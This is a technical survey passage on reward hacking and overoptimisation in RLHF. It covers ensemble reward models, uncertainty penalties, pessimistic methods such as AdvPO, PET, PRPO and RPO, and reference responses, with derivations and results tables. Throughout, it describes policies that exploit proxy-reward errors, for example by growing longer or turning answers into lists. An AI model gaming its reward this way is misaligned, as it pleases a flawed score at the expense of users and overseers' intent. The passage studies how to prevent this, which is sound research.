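Suppose that all the summaries in the comparisons are within 20 tokens of the average length, and that longer ones tend to win. Five reward models learn to add 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 points for each extra token. People, however, stop valuing extra length after 20 tokens. A summary with 100 extra tokens then gets scores between 1.8 and 2.2:

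- the mean is 2.0
- WCO gives 1.8
- UWO with λ = 0.5 gives 1.99, because the variance is only 0.02.

All three rules score this summary above one of a sensible length. The variance grows with length, but UWO would keep rewarding added length until a summary had 10,000 extra tokens. The models agree because they learned the same trend from the same data, and no comparison in that data tests whether the trend continues.

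### How far averaging can go

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves in two steps how the mean of an ensemble behaves as members are added. The proof treats each reward model rᵢ as an independent draw from all the models a training procedure could produce. Let r̄ be the average of those possible models, r* the gold reward, and R_K the mean of K members.

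1. Take the policies that are optimal for two rewards r and s, under the same KL weight β. Their gold rewards differ by at most C · SD(r*) · ‖r − s‖. Here ‖r − s‖ is the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on the reference policy's responses, SD(r*) is the standard deviation of the gold reward on those responses, and C is a constant that depends on β.

2. Suppose the members are unbiased, so that r̄ = r*. The expected squared error of their mean is

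   E‖R_K − r*‖² = (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E⟨rᵢ − r*, rⱼ − r*⟩ = v/K,

   where v is the expected squared error of one member. The angle brackets denote the average product of two members' errors. For different members that product averages zero, so only the K terms with i = j remain.

Together, the steps limit the loss in gold reward to C · SD(r*) · √(v/K). Halving this limit takes four times as many members.

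If the members have a common bias, r̄ differs from r*, and the squared error becomes

E‖R_K − r*‖² = ‖r̄ − r*‖² + v/K,

where v now measures how much members vary around r̄. The second term shrinks as K grows, but the first does not depend on K at all. The policy therefore approaches the one that is optimal for the biased reward r̄. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this as the explanation for the shared failures in the 2023 experiments.

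Which biases the members share depends on what varies between their training runs. If all members start from one pretrained model, its biases are part of r̄. If each member is pretrained with a different seed, many of those biases vary between members, and averaging reduces them. Biases in the human comparisons stay in r̄ either way, which fits the finding that diverse pretraining helped but did not stop the shared failures.

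The theorem gives a rate for large ensembles but guarantees little for an ensemble of five. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the paper's worst-case value for C is e^(2/β)/β. This is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 4.9 billion at β = 0.1, although two gold rewards in this range can differ by at most 2. The theorem also applies only to the mean, and the paper has no experiments on ensembles.

A reward model trained perfectly on comparisons can still be biased. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe a prompt with two groups of responses, such as helpful answers and safe refusals, where people compare responses only within each group. Adding M to every reward in one group and subtracting M from every reward in the other leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. But with M = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this shift multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing the first group over the second by about 22,000.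 Subtracting the score of a reference response does not remove the bias, because it shifts both groups equally.

### Correlated errors and what disagreement measures

The variance of a mean shows the same limit in simpler terms. Suppose each of K members has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out, the error of the mean has variance

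σ² (1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K).

With σ² = 1, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Error variance, K = 5 | Error variance, K = 25 | Limit for large K | Expected disagreement, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low because they measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all the judges.

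Disagreement, in the last column, is the average squared distance of the members from their mean. In every row, disagreement and the error variance for K = 5 add up to 1. Disagreement therefore measures the part of the error that averaging removes, but not the common part, which stays in the mean. A disagreement penalty can still help if common errors tend to be large on the same responses as individual errors. That is plausible when both grow with distance from the comparisons, and it would explain the gains from UWO in PPO.

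The error left after averaging the members' rewards matters more as the number of responses searched grows. If the errors are roughly normal and the average reward has error variance V, Afrin and Shihab show that the best of n responses is overrated by at most √(2V log n) on average. For n = 12,500, this bound is 4.3 for one model, measured in standard deviations of that model's error. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 3.4 for five models and 3.1 for infinitely many. Most of the possible benefit comes from the first few members, much as in the ensemble-size results.

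Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can detect an error that all members share. If five models all score a response at 3, its true reward might be 3, or it might be 0 with every model overrating it by 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or an answer that a program can check.

In one test, five judges scored 32 answers from a small language model to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave 10.8%, and the best single judge gave 7.5%. With only 120 problems, none of the differences from the mean was statistically clear. More than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so every method failed on most of the problems it could have got right.

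### Does distance from the data reveal a common error?

A measure of how far a response lies from the reward models' training data could in principle flag an error that all members share, because it does not depend on disagreement among them. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend work on such measures.

The last-layer estimate U misses collapsed features, and the length example shows another weakness. Let the embedding have a single entry, the number of tokens above the average length. If 100,000 training responses typically differ from the average by 10 tokens, M is about 10 million. For a summary with 100 extra tokens,

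U = b · 100/√10,000,000 ≈ 0.03b.

Even with b² = 15, the largest value Zhang and colleagues tried, U is only 0.12, while the reward is 2.0. U is this small because the data determines the slope very precisely within the range of lengths it covers, and the formula assumes the same slope holds at any length. Yet this summary is 10 standard deviations longer than average, so a simple outlier test would catch it.

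Miao and colleagues use that kind of test. Their InfoRM reward model compresses each response into a short vector s and learns to discard information that does not help to predict preferences. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the vectors for the supervised model's responses. This counts standard deviations while allowing for correlated features. Unlike U, it does not shrink as the number of examples grows. The policy trains on the reward minus a multiple of D.

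GPT-4 labelled the responses that showed common signs of reward hacking. Across four language models and three datasets, these responses had much larger distances than normal ones. But Miao and colleagues did not see this pattern in a standard reward model, so the result depends on how InfoRM forms its vectors and gives little support to distances computed from an ordinary last-layer embedding. The best evidence for those distances is still Zhang and colleagues' finding that U rose along with the gap between proxy and gold rewards over a training run.

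Ensemble disagreement can even increase as responses get closer to the reward model's training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which argues that conservative offline training makes later reward hacking worse, examined policies trained with DPO at several strengths of the pull towards the reference policy. Policies trained with a stronger pull produced responses closer to the average of the training data, but with more ensemble disagreement. A penalty based on that distance would have been smallest for the policies with the most ensemble disagreement. The distance measure was crude, however, because it used only the angle between a response's vector and one average vector, and ignored how the training data spreads in different directions.

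## Pessimism about the policy as a whole

The penalties described so far lower each response's score separately. But errors on different responses can partly cancel in the policy's average reward, so combining separate worst cases can be too pessimistic. Suppose one plausible reward model scores response A at 3 and response B at 1, while another scores A at 1 and B at 3. Worst-case optimisation scores both responses at 1, although neither model does, so a policy that writes A and B equally often also gets 1. Under either model, that policy's average is 2.

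Policy-level methods therefore look for the single plausible reward function that is worst for the whole policy. The max–min objective is

max over π of [ min over r in 𝒞 of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The confidence set 𝒞 contains the reward functions that are still plausible given the comparisons. A policy's pessimistic value is the lowest average reward it gets under any single function in 𝒞, with that function applied to every prompt and response. If the true reward function is in 𝒞, the policy's true average reward is at least this value.

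### Solving for the worst reward

Searching all plausible settings of a large network is intractable. In AdvPO, Zhang and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed and let the adversary change only the final layer's weights φ. The confidence set is the same region around the trained weights φ̂ that gave the last-layer estimate, with M again summarising the training embeddings. Without reference responses, the solution takes five steps:

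1. The reward φ · e(x, y) is linear in the embedding, so the policy's average reward is gᵀφ, where g is the average embedding of its responses over all prompts. The KL term does not contain φ, so the adversary only has to minimise gᵀφ.
2. Write φ = φ̂ + δ. The problem is now to minimise gᵀδ subject to δᵀMδ ≤ b².
3. With a Lagrange multiplier ν, the function to minimise is gᵀδ + (ν/2)(δᵀMδ − b²). Setting its gradient to zero gives δ = −M⁻¹g/ν.
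4. A linear function reaches its minimum on the edge of the region, so δᵀMδ = b². Substituting δ gives gᵀM⁻¹g/ν² = b², and therefore ν = √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/b.
5. The worst weights are φ̂ − b · M⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Write ‖v‖ for √(vᵀM⁻¹v), the M⁻¹ norm of v. Multiplying the worst weights by gᵀ gives the worst average reward:

**gᵀφ̂ − b‖g‖.**

The adversary has disappeared, and ordinary training can maximise what remains. PPO needs a reward for each response, which the worst weights supply:

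r(x, y) − b · e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g/‖g‖.

The deduction is large for responses whose embeddings point the same way as the policy's average embedding, and it becomes a bonus for those that point the opposite way. The average deduction over the policy's responses is exactly b‖g‖. The worst weights change as the policy learns because g changes. Zhang and colleagues also scale the adjusted rewards back up to their original size, since smaller rewards would act like a lower learning rate.

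### Comparison with a penalty on each response

Penalising each response by its own uncertainty, b‖e(x, y)‖, costs the policy b · E‖e(x, y)‖ on average. Suppose the policy writes responses with embeddings eᵢ with probabilities pᵢ. The triangle inequality states that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

b‖Σ pᵢeᵢ‖ ≤ b Σ ‖pᵢeᵢ‖ = b Σ pᵢ‖eᵢ‖.

The left side is the policy-level penalty and the right side is the average per-response penalty, so at the same b the policy-level penalty is never larger. The two are equal only when all the embeddings point in the same direction.

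Suppose M = I, b = 1 and a policy produces two responses equally often, with embeddings (1, 2) and (1, −2). The average embedding is (1, 0), so the policy-level penalty is 1. Each response on its own has a penalty of √5, about 2.24. To produce both penalties, the adversary would have to lower the second weight by 0.89 for the first response and raise it by 0.89 for the second.

Zhang and colleagues present this result as a comparison with ensemble penalties, but their proof uses the last-layer estimate on both sides, whereas ensemble methods penalise a variance with a separately tuned weight. Developers could also make a per-response penalty milder by choosing a smaller b. The more important difference is which policies the two penalties favour.

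Suppose the reward model scores these responses at 1.2 and 0.8, and there is no KL penalty. A per-response penalty subtracts 2.24 from both scores, so the policy learns to write only the first response, and its worst plausible reward is −1.04. Mixing the responses hedges against an error in the second weight, so the policy-level penalty is 1 for an even mixture but 2.24 for a policy that writes only the first response. Under this penalty, the best policy writes the first response about 52.5% of the time, which keeps its worst plausible average reward just above zero.

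### What is lost when errors cancel

A hedge protects the average but not the person who receives a particular answer. For example, a policy might handle medical questions and recipe requests equally often, with M = I and b = 1 as before. Its recipe answers have embedding (1, −2). For medical questions, it can write an ordinary answer with embedding (1, 0) or an unusual one with embedding (1, 2).

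| Medical answer | Policy-level penalty | Average per-response penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.41 | 1.62 |
| Unusual | 1.00 | 2.24 |

The policy-level penalty favours the unusual medical answer because any error in its score would offset an error in the recipe answer's score. If the second weight is 0.5 too high, the unusual medical answer is overrated by 1 and the recipe answer is underrated by 1. The average score is right, but people with medical questions get worse answers than the reward model predicted, and better recipes do not make up for that.

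The cancellation also depends on the linear model of error. Two errors offset each other only if the same mistake in the final weights causes both. If the network overrates unusual medical answers for a reason that its embedding does not capture, the recipes do not offset that error. A per-response penalty might miss the error too, but it would not lower the penalty on the unusual answers.

### Choosing the size of the confidence set

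In theory, b depends on how confident developers want to be that the region contains the ideal weights, and more confidence requires a larger b. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to determine the right confidence level for a dataset in advance, so they tried b² = 1, 5, 10 and 15.

If b is too small, the ideal weights may lie outside the region. The worst case within the region can then still be an overestimate, and the policy may keep learning the wrong behavior. At b = 0, the method is ordinary PPO. If b is too large, the region contains weights that the comparisons make very unlikely, and guarding against those weights prevents real improvements to the policy. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the same trade-off in offline reinforcement learning generally, where pessimism reduces overestimation but adds underestimation.

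Zhang and colleagues measured the average reward on held-out prompts every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward from each run. They then chose the value of b² that gave the best of these checkpoints while the average uncertainty of the policy's responses leveled off late in training.

Outside a simulation, the held-out reward has to come from the proxy, which the policy may be exploiting. Used alone, this reward would tend to favour a small b. The uncertainty check is meant to prevent that, but it relies on the same estimate as the penalty, so both will miss any error that the estimate misses.

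### Restricting change where the reward is uncertain

Another approach keeps a limit on how far the policy may move, but makes the limit tighter where the reward is less certain. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, treat a policy as a list of probabilities and write d for its change from the reference policy. They assume that each response's estimated reward has an independent, normally distributed error. If R̂ lists the estimates and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the error variances, the change has an estimated gain of dᵀR̂ with a standard error of √(dᵀΣd). Their pessimistic objective, with a constant k, is

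dᵀR̂ − k√(dᵀΣd).

This is AdvPO's formula with d in place of g and Σ in place of M⁻¹. But independence is a much stronger assumption than AdvPO's. If a policy moves all its probability to one new response whose error has a standard deviation of 1, that response adds a penalty of k. If it spreads the probability evenly over 10,000 such responses, they add only 0.01k. Those responses could all be paraphrases of one overrated answer, with nearly identical errors. In AdvPO, paraphrases with similar embeddings share their errors, so spreading probability over them barely reduces the penalty.

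For language models, Banerjee and Gopalan replace this with a KL penalty in which σ²(x, y), the variance of the response's reward, multiplies each response's log(π/π_ref). They state that the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(R̂/(kσ²)). Their proof divides by σ² inside an average over responses, which changes the problem because σ² varies between responses. The resulting formula can favour uncertain responses. For example, with a reward of −2 and k = 1, the exponential factor rises from 0.14 to 0.61 as the variance rises from 1 to 4. The correct solution subtracts a constant from R̂ before dividing, and this constant is chosen for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one.

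The experiments used GPT-2 to continue film reviews, with at most ten new tokens. Ten linear heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model supplied the rewards and variances. Banerjee and Gopalan trained several policies against each head, with the penalties set so that both methods ended at a similar KL divergence, and scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives the mean score, with the variance between policies in brackets:

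| Policies per method | Reference policy | Ordinary PPO | Variance-aware PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.19 (0.002) | 0.34 (0.060) | 0.22 (0.012) |
| 100 | 0.15 (0.012) | 0.43 (0.038) | 0.41 (0.016) |

The variance-aware policies were more consistent than the ordinary PPO policies in both batches but had a lower mean score. The method's stated aim is to reduce the risk of doing worse than the reference policy. If the scores are roughly normal, this risk was higher with the method in the smaller batch, where about 39% of variance-aware policies fell below the reference mean, compared with 27% for ordinary PPO. It was lower in the larger batch, where the figures were about 2% and 8%. Low variance reduces the risk only if the policy also improves enough on the reference.

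### Training one reward model to be pessimistic

AdvPO's adversary can change only the final layer. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, let it change the whole reward model. Their method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model before policy training begins, using the objective

min over r of max over π of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] } + w · L(r).

E_π[r] and E_ref[r] are the average rewards of the policy and of a reference policy, and L(r) is the usual loss on the human comparisons, weighted by w. The reward model must give the policy low scores relative to the reference policy while still predicting what people chose. Without subtracting E_ref[r], it could lower the objective without limit by lowering every score.

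Training a new policy after each change to the reward model would be slow and unstable, so PET considers only best-of-n policies. Among these, the one that selects with r itself always gets the highest average r, which solves the inner maximisation immediately. At each step, the supervised model generates 64 responses to a prompt and the current reward model scores them. A gradient step then lowers the score of the highest-scoring response relative to an ordinary response from the supervised model, while also fitting a batch of comparisons. The resulting single reward model needs no more compute than usual during policy training.

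Xu and colleagues prove that the best-of-n policy guided by this reward model does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data covers, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where rewards lie between −R and R. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5. The proof also assumes that the final reward model is the most pessimistic possible one for the final policy. This holds if the two are in equilibrium, which the objective does not guarantee.

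In the experiments, every policy and reward model had 1 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged TL;DR summaries against human-written ones. With best-of-n, PET raised the win rate at every n tested:

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The ordinary reward model's results were still improving at n = 128, so there was no visible overoptimisation for PET to prevent. PET seems to have made the reward model better at ranking these summaries. A later version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that the ordinary reward model favoured long responses and that PET removed most of this bias, which may explain the better ranking.

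### Does a pessimistic reward replace the KL penalty?

The later version's subtitle declares that KL regularisation is "not necessary". The main evidence is a comparison of PPO runs on TL;DR with and without the penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

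Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but improved the one trained on PET. In this setting, PET made the KL penalty unnecessary, and a policy very far from the reference policy still wrote good summaries.

It is less clear whether PET worked better than ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. The best PET policy won 40.8% of comparisons with human summaries, and PPO won 40.2%. Over two random seeds, the averages were 41.4% and 40.5%. When the judge compared the two policies' summaries directly, PET won 57.2%, which is better evidence of an advantage. On a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, PET without a KL penalty scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. PET's two-seed average was 96.1, so its second run must have scored about 93.9, below DPO.

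Xu and colleagues interpret the drop from 40.8% to 36.0% as a sign that the KL penalty excludes good policies. They list only one penalty weight, 0.05, which suited the ordinary reward. A much weaker penalty might not have harmed PET, or might even have helped it.

The theory does not explain the result either, because the theorem covers only best-of-n policies. Best-of-64 moves only about 3.2 nats from the reference policy, while the PPO policy ended 114 nats away, farther than any policy PET trained against. The good result at 114 nats is therefore an empirical observation from one epoch of training with small models, and with longer training the policy could still have learned to exploit errors in the reward model.

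AdvPO's tests do not establish whether it needs a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues set the KL weight to zero in their gold-reward simulation, where AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed close to the reference policy while ordinary PPO overoptimised. When they trained on human preferences, they used a weight of 0.05. Coste and colleagues had found that ensembles still needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimisation under PPO.

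### An adversary that keeps learning

PET fixes the reward model before policy training, so the policy may still reach errors that best-of-n sampling did not. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) updates the adversary throughout policy training. Of its two algorithms, PRPO uses a reward model and P3O uses a preference model, which takes two responses together and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. Unlike reward scores, preference models can represent circular preferences.

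With preferences, the natural objective is to maximise the policy's worst plausible win rate against any opponent. This can push a policy towards untested responses. Suppose people always prefer summary 1 to summary 2, and nobody has compared summary 3 with either. If the policy always writes summary 1, the opponent can write summary 3, and under the worst plausible preferences the policy never wins. Writing summaries 1 and 3 equally often guarantees a 25% win rate, counting a tie as half a win. The pessimistic solution therefore writes the untested summary half the time. A pessimistic reward avoids this problem by giving summary 3 a low score.

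Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to let the opponent use only responses that the comparison data covers well. They prove that people then prefer the resulting policy to any well-covered policy with probability at least

½ − 2√(Cε).

Here ε bounds the average difference between plausible preference models on the data, and C measures how far beyond the data a covered policy may go. The guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. With C = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is only 30%.

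In the simpler, practical algorithms, the policy trains to beat a moving average of its own earlier versions, while the reward or preference model trains to make the current policy lose, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions. The language-model experiments omit the term that pulls the opponent towards the comparison data, because the reference policy was already similar to that data. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested the remedy for the summary 3 problem only in small simulations with three possible outputs.

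On TL;DR, the policy had 770 million parameters and the reward and preference models had 3 billion. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, all the models had 8 billion. P3O and PRPO used a KL weight of 0.00001, and their quality did not fall over long training. The baselines needed much larger weights on TL;DR. DPO did best with a weight of 1, and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, did best with 0.1. Because Gupta and colleagues tuned these weights over a wide range, their results are better evidence than PET's that pessimism can replace the KL penalty. The results do not show whether the good policies are far from the reference policy, because the paper's text and one of its captions give conflicting accounts of which methods had the lower KL divergence on TL;DR.

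Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the responses. The win rates below compare each method's best checkpoint with those of REINFORCE and Nash-EMA, a method that uses a preference model without pessimism:

| Comparison | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, concise answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRPO against REINFORCE | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| PRPO against Nash-EMA | 58% | 24% | 58% |
| P3O against REINFORCE | 63% | 54% | 60% |
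| P3O against Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |

The ranking depends heavily on the judge's instructions about length. On TL;DR, the instructions described a rater who prefers "very short" summaries, and the pessimistic methods wrote the shortest ones. On helpfulness, PRPO lost to both baselines until the instructions also included a preference for concise answers.

The changes in style are easier to interpret because they do not depend on a judge. On helpfulness, REINFORCE turned nearly every answer into a list and Nash-EMA did so for more than half, and their answers were 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. The pessimistic policies' rate of list use was much closer to that in the human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging an ensemble did not prevent this drift towards lists. An adversary can counter such a bias even when every ordinary reward model has it, provided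 that a model without the bias fits the comparisons almost as well. Gupta and colleagues did not test an ensemble as a baseline, so their results do not show how much of the improvement an ensemble with a disagreement penalty would have matched.

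## What a reference response does to a pessimistic objective

AdvPO's full objective subtracts the average reward of a set of reference responses from the policy's average reward. This subtraction would not change which policy is best in ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can when an adversary chooses the reward, because the adversary then picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to the references. The idea comes from theoretical work on learning from comparisons.

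### Uncertainty about a difference

Comparisons show how much better one response is than another, so they can determine the difference between two scores without determining either score. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with one prompt and two responses, whose embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison is between these two responses, and their embeddings differ by (0, 1), so the data determine the reward model's second weight but contain no information about the first.

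Let Σ be the average of (e₁ − e₀)(e₁ − e₀)ᵀ over the training pairs, which is diag(0, 1) here, and let the uncertainty of a vector e be √(eᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹e). With λ = 0.0001, the uncertainty is about 100 for the response (1, 1) on its own but only about 1 for its difference from (1, 0). As λ shrinks, the uncertainty of the response grows without limit, while that of the difference never exceeds 1.

Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector v. If z is the average embedding of a policy's responses, its pessimistic value is

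(z − v)ᵀφ̂ − f · √((z − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(z − v)),

where φ̂ is the estimated weight vector and f sets the size of the confidence region. They prove that the policy with the highest pessimistic value falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times f · √((z* − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(z* − v)), where z* is the best policy's average embedding. The comparisons therefore need to be informative only along the direction from v to z*. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common embedding in the data as v.

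They also construct a problem with four responses in which maximising the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons.

### A guarantee relative to the references

These results assume that the reward is linear in known features. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow any class of reward models that contains the true reward. Their confidence set 𝒞 holds every reward model that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and their policy solves

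max over π of min over r in 𝒞 of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] },

where E_ref[r] is the average reward of the reference responses.

A policy that writes exactly like the references scores zero under every r. The policy that maximizes the pessimistic objective therefore scores at least zero in its worst case, so if the true reward is in 𝒞, it is at least as good as the references. This guarantee holds however little data there is, although with very little data the policy may be no better than the references.

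To compete with a better target policy, the method needs comparisons that cover the difference between the target and the references. Zhan and colleagues measure this coverage with a coefficient C. For each reward model, they divide its average error on that difference by its root-mean-square error on the differences in the training pairs, and C is the largest of these ratios. With N comparisons, the shortfall against the target is at most proportional to Cκ/√N, ignoring a factor for the complexity of the reward models. The factor κ reflects how little information a comparison gives when one response is far better than the other, and is about 150 for Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 5.

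Zhan and colleagues recommend drawing the references from the comparison data, which ensures that the policy is at least as good as those responses. The data must also cover whole responses, and they prove that good coverage of the individual steps is not enough. If a policy gives each of ten steps twice the probability it has in the data, it gives the whole sequence 1,024 times the probability.

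Later theory suggests that the adversary may be unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), which also defines coverage for pairs of policies, proves that a policy computed as if the estimated preferences were correct has a guarantee of the same order as an earlier pessimistic method's.

### How the reference changes the adversary's choice

In ordinary PPO, subtracting the average reward of a fixed set of references makes no difference, because that average doesn't depend on the policy.

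In AdvPO, the adversary chooses the weights φ after seeing the policy, and those weights also score the references. The derivation of the worst weights goes through as before, except that g is now a difference:

g = z − z_ref,

where z_ref is the average embedding of the references. The worst-case value is still gᵀφ̂ − b‖g‖, so the penalty depends on how far the policy is from the references, measured in units of uncertainty.

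This example again uses M = diag(101, 2), where the data cover only the first direction well, with b = 1 and a policy whose average embedding is (3, 2). The reward model's second weight is 0.5, training can change only the second entry of that embedding, and there is no KL penalty. The last column shows where that entry ends up.

| Average reference embedding | g | Penalty at (3, 2) | Second entry after training |
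|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | (3, 2) | 1.45 | 0.42 |
| (3, 1.8) | (0, 0.2) | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| (3, −1) | (0, 3) | 2.12 | −1 |

Training produces three different policies, although the data and the reward model are the same in every row. With either reference, moving one unit away along the second direction raises the estimated reward by 0.5 but adds a penalty of 1/√2, or 0.71, so the best policy matches the reference exactly. If the second weight were 0.8, the gain would exceed the penalty and the policy would move away from both references. Along the well-covered direction, the penalty is only 0.10 per unit. The reference therefore determines which departures count as uncertain, and the policy stays close to it unless the estimated gain outweighs the uncertainty.

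The pull at (3, 2) is equally strong with both references, although one penalty is 15 times the other. In both cases the adversary lowers the second weight by 0.71, so any given response's score changes by the same amount with either reference. The pull stops at a different point for each reference.

The best policy depends on the true second weight. If the weight is 0.5, the reference at 1.8 gives the best result. If it is −0.2, which is also inside the confidence region, the reference at −1 is best.

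Subtracting v can change the policy that maximises Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic value, because that value has the same form as AdvPO's. They remark that subtracting v does not change the resulting policy, which is true for a policy that maximises the estimated reward. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a related example, in which the policy that maximises worst-case return picks one action, while the policy that minimises worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best action) mixes two.

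Subtracting a reference's embedding also reduces the effect of a flaw in AdvPO's matrix M, which adds up the embeddings of single responses instead of differences, but only when the response and the reference have similar values for the feature that the comparisons never tested. In the earlier example with 100 training pairs (5, 1) and (5, −1), M greatly underestimated the uncertainty of a response with embedding (10, 0). If the reference is (10, −1), the difference is (0, 1), and M gives an uncertainty of 0.07, close to the 0.05 from a matrix based on differences. If the reference is (5, 0), the difference is (5, 0), and M still gives 0.07 while the other matrix gives 5.

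### Is a positive average reward enough?

Zhang and colleagues introduce references to keep AdvPO from being too pessimistic. They show in a lemma that references add one term to the expanded penalty, proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z_ref, which rewards the policy for moving towards the references. They argue that this term guides the policy to outperform the references as long as they are reasonably good, with a positive true reward on average.

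Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so this condition has no fixed meaning, and the sign of the average reward cannot determine whether the references help. Subtracting 2 from every true reward could change the references' average from 1 to −1, but the comparisons would be the same and AdvPO would train the same policy.

A convention can give a reward of zero a meaning. Zhu and colleagues require the true weights to sum to zero. If each possible response has its own weight, a positive reward then means that a response is better than the average of all possible responses. For a language model, that average would include every possible string of text, so almost any readable answer would get a positive reward. The regulariser that Eisenstein and colleagues use sets zero halfway between the rewards of the two responses in a training pair, so a positive reward is harder to get.

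The policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the references if the true reward is in the confidence set and training finds the policy that maximizes the pessimistic objective. The reward does not have to be positive. But the guarantee is of little use if the references are poor compared with the other answers the policy could write.

### From reference to imitation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that in one version of the objective, the pull towards the references becomes ordinary supervised training. Their adversary may choose any reward function but pays for fitting the comparisons badly:

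max over π of min over r of { η · (E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r) }.

L(r) is the usual loss on the comparisons, and η sets how pessimistic the adversary is. The simplification takes three steps:

1. Under certain conditions on the class of reward models, the maximum and minimum can change places without changing the solution.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy's part of the objective, E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), then averages β log Z(x).
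3. Solving the same formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reference response's reward cancels β log Z(x) and leaves −β log π_r(y_ref|x), plus a constant.

The method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), therefore minimises

−ηβ · log π(y_ref|x) + the DPO loss.

The first term trains the policy to write the reference response. Liu and colleagues illustrate its effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which the first beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy can minimize this loss and still write the worst response half the time. If the first response is the reference, RPO's extra term moves all the probability to it.

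The experiments used two models with about 7 billion parameters and took the human- or AI-preferred response in each pair as the reference. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO on 56% of 150 test prompts for one model and 54% for the other, each with a standard error of about four points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses higher during training. Liu and colleagues interpret this as less overoptimisation, but RPO's extra term directly trains the model to raise that probability.

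### Preferred answers or samples from the starting model

Zhang and colleagues suggest using either good answers chosen by people or samples from the supervised fine-tuned model as reference responses. In their gold-reward simulation, they used the preferred response in each comparison.

Liu and colleagues say that, at minimum, the data must cover a reference response well. Preferred responses meet this requirement because they come from the comparison data. They are usually better than the average response in the data, although a preferred response can still be poor if the alternative was worse. They are available only for prompts whose responses people have already compared.

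The starting model can write references for any prompt, but the comparisons may not include responses in its style. For Anthropic HH, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their starting model on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, while the responses in the comparisons came from Anthropic's models. References from the starting model also pull the policy toward that model, as the KL penalty already does.

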